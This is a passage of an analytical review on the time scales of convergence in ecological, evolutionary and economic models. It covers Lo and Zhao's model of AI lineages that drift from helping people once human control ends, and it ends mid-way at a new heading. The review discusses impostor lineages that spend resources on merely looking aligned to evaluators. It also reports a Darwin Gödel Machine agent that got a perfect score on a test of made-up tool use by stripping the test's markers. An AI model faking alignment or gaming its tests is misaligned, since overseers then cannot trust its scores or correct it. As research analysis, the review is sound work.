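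One way to get such a long transient is to pass close to an unstable equilibrium. Imagine an island with deer but no wolves. The deer population returns to what the grass can support after a bad winter, but this equilibrium is unstable because if a few wolves arrived, they would multiply. Mathematicians call it a saddle, meaning that the system moves towards it in some directions and away from it in others. While there are very few wolves, the island looks the same as it would without them.

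Near the saddle, the wolves face the same logarithmic delay as a rare business practice. If their numbers grow continuously at 10% a year, they take 46 years to visibly affect the deer when they start at a hundredth of the number needed, and 92 years when they start at a ten-thousandth. Ecologists have also found that the delay can recur. In some predator–prey cycles, the predators crash to very low numbers each time, and the system returns to linger near the saddle.

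A system can also linger where an equilibrium used to be. Suppose that conditions have worsened just enough to abolish a stable state, and let x measure the distance from the place where it vanished. A standard equation for this situation is

dx/dt = ε + x²

where ε is how far conditions have gone beyond the critical point. If ε is negative, there are two equilibria, one of them stable. If it is positive, there are none, but x still moves very slowly near zero, where the right-hand side is only ε. The whole passage takes about π/√ε. With time in years, this is 31 years for ε = 0.01 and 314 years for ε = 0.0001. Ecologists call what remains a ghost, and a field study conducted during those three centuries could easily report a healthy, stable population.

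The two mechanisms have different implications for policy. Near a saddle, removing a handful of wolves delays the transition by decades. Near a ghost, shifting conditions back by the small amount ε restores the stable state, and the system returns to it if it has not yet moved too far. Both interventions take the least effort when the system has visibly changed the least.

Long transients also occur when one part of a system changes much more slowly than the rest. Spruce budworm, an insect that strips conifers in North America, can multiply explosively within a few years, but an outbreak needs a mature forest, and trees take decades to grow. For most of that time, the age of the trees is a much better predictor of the next outbreak than the number of insects.

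### Getting worse on the way to recovery

Even a system that is certain to recover can first move further from its equilibrium. Neubert and Caswell (1997), in *Alternatives to resilience for measuring the responses of ecological systems to perturbations*, criticised ecologists for judging stability by the long-run rate of return, which describes the last part of the recovery but not this early movement.

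Take two quantities, x and y, each measured as a distance from equilibrium, that follow

dx/dt = −x + 10y and dy/dt = −2y

Both x and y return to zero, and in the long run the disturbance shrinks at a rate of 1 per year. If only y is disturbed, starting one unit above zero, it pushes x up as it declines, and x reaches 2.5 after about eight months. x doesn't fall back below 1 until more than two years after the disturbance. If the 10 in the first equation were a 1, the equilibrium and the long-run rate would be the same, but no disturbance would grow.

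Neubert and Caswell proposed measuring this directly. They defined reactivity as the fastest rate at which any disturbance can initially grow. Reactivity is about 3.5 per year for the equations above and negative with the weaker link between y and x. They also suggested reporting the peak amplification and when it occurs.

A temporary decline can wipe out a real population. A model may predict that a fish stock will recover fully from a disturbance, but if the stock first falls to a few dozen animals, bad luck could kill the rest. Similarly, in models of AI, proof that wages or human influence eventually return to a good level is only partly reassuring if people could lose their savings or political rights in the meantime.

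### What slows a process and what hastens it

When change depends on replacing a stock, such as machines, careers or trees, it can go only as fast as the stock is replaced. For human oversight, the stocks might be trained reviewers, long-term contracts and old computer systems. Change is also slow when the force driving it is weak, as it is near an unstable equilibrium or when conditions have just passed the point where an equilibrium disappears. It is slow, too, when nobody gains by moving until many others have moved.

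Convergence is faster when advantages are large, when small groups can switch on their own, and when decision-makers look ahead instead of waiting for results. It speeds up most when a change reaches everyone at once. For example, a software supplier could reduce oversight at thousands of banks in one day by removing an approval step from a program they all use, without any bank growing at another's expense or copying a rival.

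Several of these features can be present at once, and one that speeds up change doesn't necessarily offset one that slows it down. For example, a bank may be able to switch off its human checks overnight but need consent from an insurer that reviews its terms once a year. The bank may then have to wait a year.

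## How quickly do evolutionary models of humans and AI converge?

Most theorems in Lo and Zhao's coevolution paper describe where AI behaviour ends up after unlimited time. In an appendix, they estimate that getting there through natural selection alone would take hundreds to thousands of AI generations. The learning and search they study in their companion paper could reduce this to a few dozen.

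### Why selection might favour helping people

The AI population in the model consists of instances, each a fixed amount of computing power. Instances that share weights and a training recipe form a lineage. An AI generation is one cycle of training and deployment. In each generation, an instance either spends a fraction c of its resources on a service to people, which Lo and Zhao call alignment, or uses them all to replicate itself. The aligned share is the fraction of a lineage's instances that help people. It differs from the overseen share because an AI system can help people without anyone checking it.

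AI's dependence on people favours helpful lineages only if people restore helpful systems first when a whole lineage fails. Otherwise helping gives a lineage no advantage, because a larger or more capable human population can support every lineage, including those that contributed nothing. A whole-lineage failure happens with probability p per generation, and people then restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s.

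Suppose that p is 5%, c is 10%, people restore only aligned instances, and AI cannot restore itself. A wholly self-directed lineage grows fastest until the first failure, which destroys it. A wholly aligned lineage survives but gives up 10% of its growth factor in every normal generation. A lineage with half its instances aligned gives up 5% and loses the other half when a failure comes. Over 20 generations with one failure, it ends up about 40% larger than the wholly aligned lineage.

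Half turns out to be the best possible share in this example. When people offer restoration but no other reward, the share that selection favours is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + u)/(2s − 1)

where u is the lineage's capacity to restore itself, divided by people's capacity to restore it. The formula needs s above one half, and a result below zero or above one counts as zero or one. If people direct their help correctly only 80% of the time, f* falls from 50% to 18%. At 70% it is zero. It is also zero, however well people direct their help, once AI can restore itself a little more than half as well as people can.

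### How long selection takes

Many of the paper's results assume that AI behaviour moves to f* at once whenever conditions change. Lo and Zhao call this a time-scale approximation, and Appendix B examines how good it is. Lemma B.1 considers a lineage with the best aligned share that starts at a fraction z₀ of the size of some other lineage. The expected number of generations until it draws level is at least

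ln(1/z₀) / (I* − I)

where I* and I are the two lineages' average logarithmic growth rates per generation. This is the same arithmetic as for a rare business practice, with the growth gap in place of s.

The difference in growth rate between lineages can be very small. In the example above, the half-aligned lineage outgrows a wholly aligned one by 0.017 per generation. If it starts at a hundredth of the other's size, it needs at least 276 generations to catch up. Against a lineage that is 60% aligned, its advantage is only 0.0009, and catching up from the same starting point takes at least 4,900 generations. Selection becomes very slow near the best share because the growth rate barely changes with behaviour there.

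Failures also make the process noisy. A single failure halves the half-aligned lineage relative to the wholly aligned one, erasing what it gains in about 13 normal generations. With failures in 5% of generations, chance outweighs the underlying trend for roughly the first hundred generations. Someone who followed the two lineages for 50 generations could easily misjudge which one selection favours.

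### After human control ends

People currently decide which AI systems to deploy, fund and copy. Lo and Zhao model this control as a penalty on the replication of systems that people judge to be self-directed. This control can work quickly. In one of their examples, alignment reduces an instance's offspring by 10%, evaluators misjudge one instance in ten, and the penalty removes 30% of an instance's offspring. Genuinely aligned lineages then outgrow self-directed ones by 0.18 per generation, and rise from 10% to 90% of the two groups' total in about 25 generations.

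A harsher penalty of 90% can backfire, because mistaken punishments harm honest lineages so much that lineages gain an advantage by devoting 15% of their resources to merely looking aligned. But that advantage is only 0.037 per generation, so the impostors need about 118 generations to make the same advance against honest lineages. The failure would be hard to notice because the evaluators' scores would look good throughout.

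Lo and Zhao simulated what happens when control stops. They started with equal numbers of 101 types of lineage, ranging from wholly self-directed to wholly aligned. For 40 AI generations, self-directed actions carried a 30% penalty and people gave out rewards in normal times. Then both the penalty and the rewards ended, leaving only restoration after failures. They ran 500 random sequences of failures for each of three combinations of p, c and s. In the long run, the aligned share settles at 0.48, 0.20 or 0.38, depending on the combination.

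With 50 AI generations to one human generation, the aligned share averaged at least 0.87 over the first human generation in all three cases. It took a median of 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human generations, to come within 0.05 of its final value, depending on the case. The case that ends at 0.20 is the most worrying, because people in this example need an aligned share of at least one third to avoid eventual decline. They could live their whole lives among mostly helpful AI systems while selection was lowering the aligned share toward a level their descendants would not survive.

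### Why another example looks much faster

Elsewhere in the paper, Lo and Zhao calculate that alignment can decline rapidly once control ends. In their example, the ratio of the fully aligned type to the self-directed type falls to 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077 of its starting value within one human generation, or 50 AI generations. This seems hard to reconcile with an average aligned share of 0.87 over a period of the same length.

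Part of the explanation is that people in the example restore aligned and self-directed instances equally often, so nothing offsets the 5% disadvantage an aligned lineage has in every normal generation. In the simulation, people favour aligned instances, which is why the long-run shares are above zero. Selection there reduces alignment to a lower level and weakens as the population approaches that level.

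The starting mixture matters even more. The factor of 0.077 multiplies the ratio of the two types, so its effect on their shares depends on the starting ratio. If the two types begin in equal numbers, the aligned type's share falls from 50% to 7% after 50 generations. If aligned instances begin with a lead of a million to one, they still lead by 77,000 to one, and the change in their share would be too small to notice.

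Forty generations of control can produce a lead of that size. If alignment lowers fitness by 10% and the rewards for it just offset that loss, a 30% penalty per generation cuts the wholly self-directed type's size relative to the aligned type to 0.7⁴⁰ of its starting value, less than a millionth. Even with the fast erosion of the first example, the self-directed type would then need about 280 generations to catch up. Partly aligned types would start to gain earlier, but control would have made them rarer too.

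### From generations to years

Lo and Zhao put the length of an AI generation at three months to a year, which gives 25 to 120 AI generations per human generation. The table uses these lengths to convert their simulated adjustment times, except in the last row, which assumes a much faster cycle for comparison.

| Length of an AI generation | 50 generations | 600 generations | 2,200 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
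| One year | 50 years | 600 years | 2,200 years |
| Six months | 25 years | 300 years | 1,100 years |
| Three months | 12.5 years | 150 years | 550 years |
| One week | about 1 year | about 12 years | about 42 years |

Shortening generations from half a year to one week reduces the adjustment from a period as long as many states have existed to one that fits within a career. It also shortens the period in which alignment averages 0.87 or more from 25 years to one year.

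The table rests on the strong assumption that changing the length of a generation leaves everything that happens within it the same. Lo and Zhao note that p and c are both measured per cycle. A failure probability of 5% means one failure every ten years if a generation lasts six months, but one every 20 weeks if it lasts a week. Shorter cycles might instead spread the same yearly risks and costs over more generations. Then p and c would both fall 26-fold, the growth gap per generation would fall by about the same factor, and the adjustment would still take 300 to 1,100 years. Faster release cycles therefore speed up the adjustment only if each cycle involves about as much selection as a longer one did.

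The endpoint can also change. If failures still happen once a decade but helping people uses 10% of resources in every weekly cycle, p/c drops from 0.5 to about 0.02, and selection favours almost no alignment.

Some of the paper's other results depend on human generations, which last 25 to 30 years. Lo and Zhao prove that people who direct their help at aligned AI will disappear if everyone shares the benefits equally, because only they make the effort. In the model, people pass this habit on to their descendants. If it lowered their growth by 0.05 per generation, their share of the population would take about 88 generations, or 2,200 years, to fall from 90% to 10%. People who could copy their neighbours would abandon the habit much sooner, but the model does not include copying.

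### A race that early luck can decide

Equilibrium analysis is least informative when a model has two endpoints and chance decides between them. Lo and Zhao construct such a case by letting people's capacity to restore AI grow with the human population. A larger population then means more restoration, which raises the share of aligned AI that selection favours and helps the population grow further. The loop can also run in reverse, shrinking the population. AI in this version can partly restore itself, so it can survive without people.

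In the simulated example, people need an aligned share above 0.32. By the formula for f*, selection favours a share that high only once people can restore AI nearly six times as well as AI can restore itself, and at the start they are well short of this. AI is scarce at first and does little harm, so the human population grows and its capacity rises. The AI population also grows, and its self-directed activity does increasing damage. The outcome depends on whether the aligned share passes 0.32 before the damage turns human growth negative.

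Lo and Zhao show two runs with identical parameters and starting populations. In one, five failures hit AI during the first human generation and slow its growth. The aligned share passes the threshold in human generation 4, and the human population then grows without limit. In the other run, only one failure occurs during the first human generation. AI multiplies faster, human growth turns negative, the favoured aligned share drops to zero, and the human population declines towards zero.

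Humans won within 10 human generations in 52% of 1,000 random sequences of failures, and might have won later in some of the others. Ten generations last 250 to 300 years, yet a difference of four failures in the first 25 or 30 years was associated with opposite outcomes in the two runs. Slowing the growth of AI early in such a process could change its endpoint, even if the slowdown lasted only a few decades.

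The 52% is not a forecast, partly because the race simulation assumes that AI behaviour adjusts to f* at the start of every human generation. In Appendix B, the same adjustment takes 12 to 45 human generations, longer than the whole race. The two simulations use different parameters, but the comparison suggests that real AI populations would keep their initial behaviour for much of the race. This delay would help people if training had made the AIs highly aligned, but if they started out self-directed, growing human capacity would have little effect on their behaviour until it was too late.

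The race also requires AI that can sustain itself without people. When Lo and Zhao remove AI's ability to restore itself, a decline in the human population leaves AI more exposed to failures, so the AI population collapses and the human population recovers. The two populations can rise and fall repeatedly, but the human population never converges to zero.

### When AI systems learn and search

Appendix B relies on selection alone. The companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, also covers learning and search, which are much faster. Lo and Zhao imagine a choice between two actions, where each succeeds in one state of the environment and fails in the other. If the first action succeeds 40% of the time, the best lineage is one in which 40% of individuals choose it. When that probability shifts to 60%, the lineage is no longer the best and grows more slowly.

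The long-run speed of convergence depends on different quantities under each mechanism. Under selection alone, the remaining loss shrinks at a rate of 2Δ per generation, where Δ is the growth advantage of the individuals who are already adapted. If the others learn, closing a fraction λ of the gap each generation, the rate is −2 ln(1 − λ). This rate doesn't depend on Δ, because learning makes the two groups increasingly alike and so weakens the effect of selection. Search among variants adds a term that depends on the number of variants and on how far a single variant can reach.

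Search always beats learning alone in this model, but learning beats selection in the long run only if λ is greater than 1 − e^(−Δ). In the paper's example Δ is 0.081, so the threshold is 7.8%. Slow learning can hold a population back, because the learners improve just enough to avoid being replaced by individuals who already had the right behaviour. With λ at 1%, removing 99% of the lost growth takes 223 generations, about 50% longer than under selection alone.

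This ranking also describes only the long run, so it can mislead in the same way as the others. When λ is 5%, the condition fails and selection eventually leaves a smaller loss than learning does. But if one individual in 10,000 is adapted at the start, learning would remove 99% of the loss in about 45 generations, because it avoids the seed penalty. Selection would overtake learning only after about 300 generations, when the remaining loss was less than a trillionth of its original size.

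Generating more variants speeds convergence, but with diminishing returns. When a single variant can close at most half the gap, the time to remove 99% of the loss falls from 6.2 generations with one variant to 4.1 with five and 3.7 with twenty. Even an unlimited number would not quite double the long-run rate. If a lucky variant can close the whole gap, the contribution of search grows without limit, but only as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n, where n is the number of variants. As an example of large-scale search, Lo and Zhao cite the roughly 10,000 AI agents that OpenAI ran at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In their model, going from one variant to 10,000 raises the rate about ninefold.

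These gains are per generation, and the gains per year may be different. If a developer can test all the variants at the same time, a generation need not take any longer. If the tests have to run one after another, each extra variant lengthens the generation, and beyond some number, adding more slows progress. With λ at 10% and each test taking a twentieth as long as the rest of the generation, the best number of variants is nine when a variant can close the whole gap, and three when it can close at most a fifth of it.

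Learning could make the coevolution model converge much faster. If AI lineages closed a tenth of the remaining gap to f* in each generation, an aligned share that started at 0.9 would come within 0.05 of a long-run value of 0.48 in about 20 generations, and of 0.20 in about 25. With half-year generations, that is 10 to 13 years instead of 300 to 1,100.

But a lineage probably could not learn f* so easily. Without rewards in normal times, self-directed behaviour does better in every generation except those with a failure, which may be one in twenty. A system that learned from its recent results would learn not to help people, and nothing would correct this until a failure came and nobody restored it. Learning might therefore quickly push the aligned share below f* and towards zero.

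### Fast progress towards the wrong target

The companion paper has a theorem about errors of this kind. Lo and Zhao suppose that the evaluator who picks the best variant has a slightly wrong idea of what is best. By the evaluator's own measure, the system improves exactly as fast as it would with the right target. But its true performance stops short of the best possible, and adding more variants only makes it reach the wrong target sooner.

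Selection can still correct the mistake if some individuals already behave correctly, but the correction is slowest when the error is small. Suppose that the best behaviour is to choose the first action 60% of the time and the evaluator aims for 55%. With one variant per generation, the system closes nine tenths of the distance to 55% in about six generations. Individuals who choose the first action 60% of the time then have a growth advantage of only 0.005. If they start as one in 10,000, they need about 1,800 generations to become as numerous as the others, about 16 times as long as if the others had never improved.

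Lo and Zhao connect this to an incident with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of AI agents that rewrite their own code. One descendant got a perfect score on a test meant to detect made-up tool use by removing the markers the test relied on. An outside check on actual results would have caught this at once, whereas selection among agents would have acted only after the fault did enough harm for agents carrying it to become less common. Lo and Zhao therefore call for independent evaluation, and for slowing or suspending self-improvement when nobody can assess its safety fast enough.

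### Numbers that nobody has measured

The parameters in both papers are illustrative. Lo and Zhao say that no record exists of events matching their definition of a common failure, so p is highly uncertain. They also say it is difficult to estimate the accuracy of human help, AI's ability to restore itself and AI's effect on human population growth, and they describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. Nobody has measured the companion paper's learning rate, reach of a variant or initial share of adapted individuals in real AI systems. A generation in that paper is one improvement cycle for a model or agent, which could be much shorter than a cycle of training and deployment.

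Lo and Zhao tested how much the parameters matter by drawing 400,000 random combinations from wide ranges and checking whether selection would favour enough alignment for humans to survive. It did in 2.4% of the draws, and in 99.7% when they shifted four of the ranges in a favourable direction. The ranges are guesses, so neither figure is a probability of survival.

Other models of coexistence are even harder to convert into calendar time. Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, proves that humans and AI converge to a single stable equilibrium if self-limitation and governance are strong enough relative to the human–AI coupling. In the simulations, a well-governed society recovers from a shock in 23.2 units of time, and one without governance in 41.4. These units don't correspond to days or years, so the recovery times can only be compared with each other.

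The dates in Lo and Zhao's model could shift widely with the cost of alignment, c, which their sensitivity test varies from 2% to 50%. If people restore all AI systems equally and failures are rare, wholly aligned lineages fall from 90% to 10% of a population shared with self-directed ones in about 218 generations when c is 2%, and in about six when c is 50%. With half-year generations, those times are about 109 years and three years.

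## How long do economic models take to make human labour marginal?

Economic models measure growth in years, so they don't have to convert AI generations into calendar time. Their weakness is usually that the modeller has to supply an input, such as the growth of computing power. Restrepo's proof that labour's share of income converges to zero, for example, contains no date, but readers can derive one with a little algebra if they assume a growth path for computing power.

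### How wages survive while labour's share disappears

The proof assumes that AI becomes able to do every kind of work that people do, using some finite amount of computing power (compute), and that compute grows without limit. The amount needed for a job may be so large that nobody would choose to use it. For example, a machine therapist might need huge amounts of compute to make up for lacking a human touch, but Restrepo still counts AI as able to do the job.

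Restrepo then divides work according to whether growth depends on it. Work is a bottleneck if, for the economy to grow indefinitely, either the amount of that work must also grow or its value must rise without limit. Bottlenecks probably include energy and food production, science and national defence. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. This may include crafts, hospitality and academic economics.

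AI eventually takes part in every kind of bottleneck work. If only people could maintain power lines, the hours available for it would stay fixed while the rest of the economy grew, and pay would rise until the job was worth using compute for. This work doesn't stay exclusively human through comparative advantage, the principle that trading partners gain by specialising, because a fixed workforce can't supply all of an essential service to a growing economy. Some supplementary work stays human because it is never valuable enough to justify the compute.

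From then on, a worker doing the same work as AI earns what the saved compute is worth. Suppose 1,000 people each do work that would otherwise occupy ten chips, so each person earns as much as ten chips do. If the economy has 10,000 chips, people receive half of all income. If the number of chips then grows to 990,000, people receive 1%, although nobody's wage has fallen.

In general, let Q be total compute and H be human work measured in compute, meaning the compute needed to replace everyone at the most demanding work they can do. Labour's share of income is then at most

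H / (Q + H)

The share is lower if some people do supplementary work that isn't automated, because firms leave such work to people only when their labour is cheaper than the compute needed to replace it.

Restrepo also proves that total wages end up at least as high as they were before AI. If a small group of workers could produce more in a zone without AI, working as people used to, than they add to the AI economy, moving them there would raise total output. That can't happen in a competitive economy that already makes the most of its resources. The argument weakens if the group needs land or energy and has to outbid the AI economy for it. Thompson and colleagues add that today's workers start from partial automation, not from none, and that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job.

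### Putting years on the limit

At this upper limit, the odds of labour's share are H to Q. If H stays constant, the log odds fall each year by the growth rate of Q. The growth of compute therefore determines how fast the limit falls, as selection strength determines how fast oversight declines.

Restrepo puts current compute, Q, at about 10²¹ operations per second and equates one person's work with 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, based on estimates for the human brain. For 8 billion people, the total, H, is between 8 × 10²⁴ and 8 × 10²⁷, or 8,000 to 8 million times Q. The upper limit on labour's share is currently above 99.9%, and it starts to matter only when Q comes close to H.

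| Growth of compute | Years until the limit is 50% (Q = H) | Years until the limit is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 10–17 | 15–22 |
| 40% a year | 27–47 | 40–61 |
| 29% a year | 35–62 | 53–80 |

The fastest rate is an assumption representing a lasting boom in AI chips, and is well above any rate in Restrepo's historical figures. The slowest rate is the average those figures imply for 1980 to 2007. The 40% rate lies between that average and the 54% they imply for 2007 to 2023.

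Restrepo's figure for current compute comes from an estimate for early 2023, so it is now too low. If the true figure were thirty times higher, every date would come forward by under four years if compute grows 2.5-fold a year, and by about ten years if it grows 40% a year. The thousandfold uncertainty about the brain's computing power has a larger effect, shifting the dates by 7.5 years at the faster rate and about 20 at the slower one.

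Better algorithms could bring the dates forward much more, because they reduce the compute needed to replace a person. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, or roughly a threefold gain each year. If H shrank that fast while Q grew 2.5-fold a year, Q would reach H in four to eight years. Restrepo's long-run formula assumes that this kind of progress has ended.

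Restrepo mentions an eventual 10⁵⁴ operations per second to illustrate how far the process could go. Labour's share would then be less than one part in 10²⁶. Reaching that level would take 83 years even at 2.5-fold annual growth, but labour's share would have dropped below 1% more than 60 years earlier.

### A gradual decline or a sudden one

All these dates depend on the assumption that AI can already do every kind of work. Until it can, people who do essential work that AI can't may earn far more than the formula allows, however much compute exists. Restrepo describes two extreme ways the transition could unfold.

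In one scenario, AI can do the work but compute is scarce. Firms automate the least demanding tasks first, and workers gradually move to harder ones. Some groups' wages may dip for a while, but total wages rise throughout. No worker in this scenario earns more than the cost of the compute that would do the same job, so the limit H/(Q + H) applies from the start and the table's dates make sense.

When compute is plentiful and the only obstacle is not knowing how to automate a job, firms switch as soon as someone works out how. Employment in that job drops at once, and the wages of the people who did it may jump up or down. When AI becomes able to do the last task that a group of workers can do, their wages always drop, because they lose the premium they earned for being the only ones able to do it.

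If AI remains unable to do one essential kind of work for 25 years while compute grows 2.5-fold a year, Q will be at least 1,000 times H by the end of that period. When AI learns to do the work, labour's share will immediately fall below 0.1%, from whatever level the scarcity of that work had supported. An economist who tracked labour's share during the 25 years might have seen no decline.

### Whether compute can keep growing

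Thompson and colleagues think the path may matter more than its endpoint, but their view depends on the transition being slow. They argue that growth in compute might slow, that some tasks might need far more compute than others, and that AI could remain more expensive than people long after it can do the work. For many tasks that computer vision could already handle, they argue that this could last for decades.

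Some of their evidence from 2025 is now out of date. They cite ARC-AGI-2, a test of whether an AI can work out and apply unfamiliar rules, as evidence that certain abilities improve slowly even with much more compute. The best AI score in August 2025 was 16%, against a human average of 62%. AI systems have since scored far higher, so the 2025 result is no longer good evidence of a lasting gap in abstract reasoning. Physical work, or work where customers want a person, could still be slow to automate.

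Their data on chips also give a poor picture of current growth. In these data, the performance of ordinary microprocessors improved by 52% a year from 1994 to 2003 but by only 4% a year from 2015 to 2018. AI chips kept improving for longer, and these figures don't count the growth in total compute that comes from companies buying more chips.

Thompson and colleagues' concern about spending has held up better. They attribute most of the hardware-driven improvement in language models to buying more hardware. By their figures, hardware became 45 times more efficient between 2014 and 2023, or about 53% a year. If that continues, increasing compute 2.5-fold each year requires spending on chips to rise by about 64% a year. Spending would grow more than 100-fold in ten years and more than 4,000-fold in seventeen. Even if it started at $100 billion a year, less than the world spends now, a 4,000-fold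 rise would bring it to $400 trillion a year, several times current world output. The shortest dates in the table therefore require faster progress in hardware or algorithms, or an economy growing extraordinarily fast. Thompson and colleagues accordingly urge economists to model the production of compute instead of assuming its growth.

They also question whether AI could ever replace work whose value depends on a human doing it, such as that of athletes. This limit on AI would do less to protect labour's share. They show that output can grow without limit even if AI never does such work, provided growth doesn't require more of it. If the value of that work stays bounded as output grows, its share of the economy goes to zero.

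### When scarcity favours people

Human work might instead become more valuable as machines improve. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model an economy in which every task is essential and doing more of one hardly makes up for doing less of another. They call such tasks weak links. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, and in their model unlimited software would raise GDP by less than 2%. Unlimited output from half of all paid human work would raise GDP by less than 20%, because the remaining tasks would limit total output.

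Weak links also affect who gets the income. Suppose that income is split equally between machines and people, and that mach
output then doubles while human output stays the same. At the degree of substitution that Jones and Tonetti assume, the ratio of human to machine income rises fivefold and labour's share goes from 50% to 83%. The price of the machines' output falls so far that the total income from it falls too. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives information technology as a real example. It has become vastly more powerful since the 1980s, yet its share of American value added has stayed below 5%.

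Automation has the opposite effect, since each task that machines take over moves income from workers to the owners of machines. Which effect is larger in the long run depends on the last few tasks left to workers.

| What happens to the last human tasks | Labour's long-run share of income | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take over all of them by some date | 0% | Explodes |
| People's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | About 62% | Much faster than today, or explodes |
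| People keep 3% of tasks for ever | 100% | Falls back to about 0.5% a year |

In the middle case, people do almost nothing and still earn most of the income, because the little they do is indispensable.

Jones and Tonetti chose these cases to illustrate the possibilities, since data on past automation can't show whether machines will ever do the last 3% of tasks. The next few decades may not settle it either. In the version of the model that continues historical trends, growth and income follow indistinguishable paths in all three cases for about 75 years, so the same observations would be compatible with labour ending up with all of the income or none of it.

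When labour becomes marginal depends mainly on how fast machines improve. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has grown 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's in American private business since 1950. If that continues, economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above their old trend. If the whole economy instead automates like the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If machines can do every task, labour's share of income vanishes at about the same time. Infinite income is impossible, so the model must leave out physical limits.

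These numbers are preliminary and have already changed. The March 2026 version has growth of just under 10% in 2040 for the fast case, while Jones's slides from May have 13%. Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, has full automation leading to infinite income in about two centuries. The timelines range from a few decades to two centuries because they rest on different assumptions about speed, but they reach the same endpoint.

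The historical estimate of speed is fragile too. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated them in different years. They call this measurement "heroic". When they halve the resulting rate of automation, the smallest productivity gap consistent with the data drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

### Objections to slow automation

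Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that an earlier version of the model uses building blocks that would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years ago and leaves out what may be special about AI. In the model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks according to a fixed pattern. In reality, companies would direct their research at the tasks that hold back growth, because those are the most profitable to automate. The model also doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI that speeds up its own improvement. And it has no digital workers, which companies could multiply far faster than the human population grows.

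Most of these changes would shorten the time to full automation, but one of Coey's suggestions could keep people important for longer. In the model, either a machine or a person does each task, but in practice people often use AI as a tool. If better machines made workers more productive at the scarcest tasks, growth could accelerate while people kept doing those tasks. Coey acknowledges that such extensions are much easier to propose than to build, and doesn't estimate how far they would shift the dates.

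Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) raises a similar objection and gives dates. It predicts that robots will do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and that economic growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2040. It argues that energy or some other input might still limit growth, but human labour mostly wouldn't. The disagreement is about whether the remaining human tasks will be automated one at a time, as in the historical data, or nearly all together once a sufficiently general machine exists. Data that end between 2017 and 2023 can't settle this. The 2030 date relies on extrapolating progress in AI software to physical work, which is also unproven.

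Some risks could arrive quickly even if growth stays slow. In an essay with the same title as the slides, Jones notes that when a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, damaging one link can do a lot of harm. An AI that is superhuman only at software could help a criminal attack the financial system while the economy still grows at 2% or 3% a year.

### Waiting for firms to adopt

In Restrepo's model and in Jones and Tonetti's, firms switch to machines as soon as it is profitable. Song's *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) adds a delay. In the model, AI's capability grows exponentially, which raises the fraction of work it can do and lowers its cost. In each period, firms close part of the gap between what they have automated and what they could automate, and they close it faster once AI costs less than a worker's wage.

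In Song's numerical example, AI becomes as cheap as human labour at time 31.2, can do 99% of the work at 39.7, and has replaced people in 99% of it at 49.0. But Song doesn't specify the unit of time. Near-complete replacement would take about half a century if the unit is a year, or about four years if it is a month. The parameters are illustrative, so they give no basis for choosing between the two.

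The order of events is still informative. Human employment first grows by 30% over 26 periods, because the total amount of work expands and AI is too expensive to replace many people, then falls to less than 2% of its starting level by time 49. The last steps also go faster than in models with a constant advantage. Because AI capability grows exponentially, the share of work AI can technically do takes 8.7 periods to rise from 90% to 99%, and only 5.1 more to reach 99.9%.

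Song also shows that profits fall to zero as human work disappears, but this follows from the Marxian assumption that only human labour creates new value. The adoption times don't depend on that assumption.

### Losing income and losing influence

Labour's share of income could fall to zero while people still received all the income, as long as people owned the machines. The outcome would then depend on how many people owned them. Restrepo suggests paying a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource like land and sharing out the returns. Either policy could leave people rich without work, provided they had enough political influence to keep it in place.

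Workers could also lose political influence before they lose their share of income. Thompson and colleagues warn that the shareholders of AI companies might gain so much political power that workers no longer earn what they add to output. Restrepo's result that total wages hold up would then fail, even if all its technical premises were true. If people instead keep the last 3% of tasks for ever, labour ends up with all the income, but governments might still no longer need most citizens as soldiers or officials. None of these growth models has a variable for political influence, so the date when labour loses its share of income can't be used as the date when people lose influence.

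*The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025) models influence directly, without AI. Families or groups compete repeatedly over resources such as public money, and those with more power relative to the others are more likely to win. Power takes investment to build and decays without upkeep. Closely matched rivals push each other to keep investing, but those who fall far behind find further investment pointless and let their power decay.

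Papazyan proves that equality can't last in a large enough society if nobody intervenes from outside. With N equally powerful players, each player's gain from a little more power is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which shrinks as N grows, while the upkeep on that power stays the same. In one of Papazyan's numerical examples, full equality is stable among twelve players but not among thirteen. Larger societies end up with a few powerful players or only one. A large shock can move a society towards a different outcome, but the closer it is to the outcome it is heading for, the larger the shock has to be.

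The model has an equation for how power changes over time, so a simulation could show how many periods the process takes. In the same example, a player with maximum power who stops investing loses all of it in ten periods. But Papazyan doesn't fit the equation to historical data, so a period could be a year or a generation, and the model can't yet be used to estimate when its long-run result would arrive. Income also has no effect on power in the model, because players don't have to pay for power out of what they earn. Papazyan is developing a version in which players also accumulate productive capital and have to choose between investing in production and investing in power.

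## How fast do markets and organisations replace old practices in reality?

We can estimate the selection strength s from a practice's share at just two dates, whatever caused the change. Historians have recorded such shares for factory motors and horses, and since 2025 software companies have published them for AI agents. The evidence on investors and firms is less tidy, but it shows how weak selection between competitors can be.

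### Investors who are wrong

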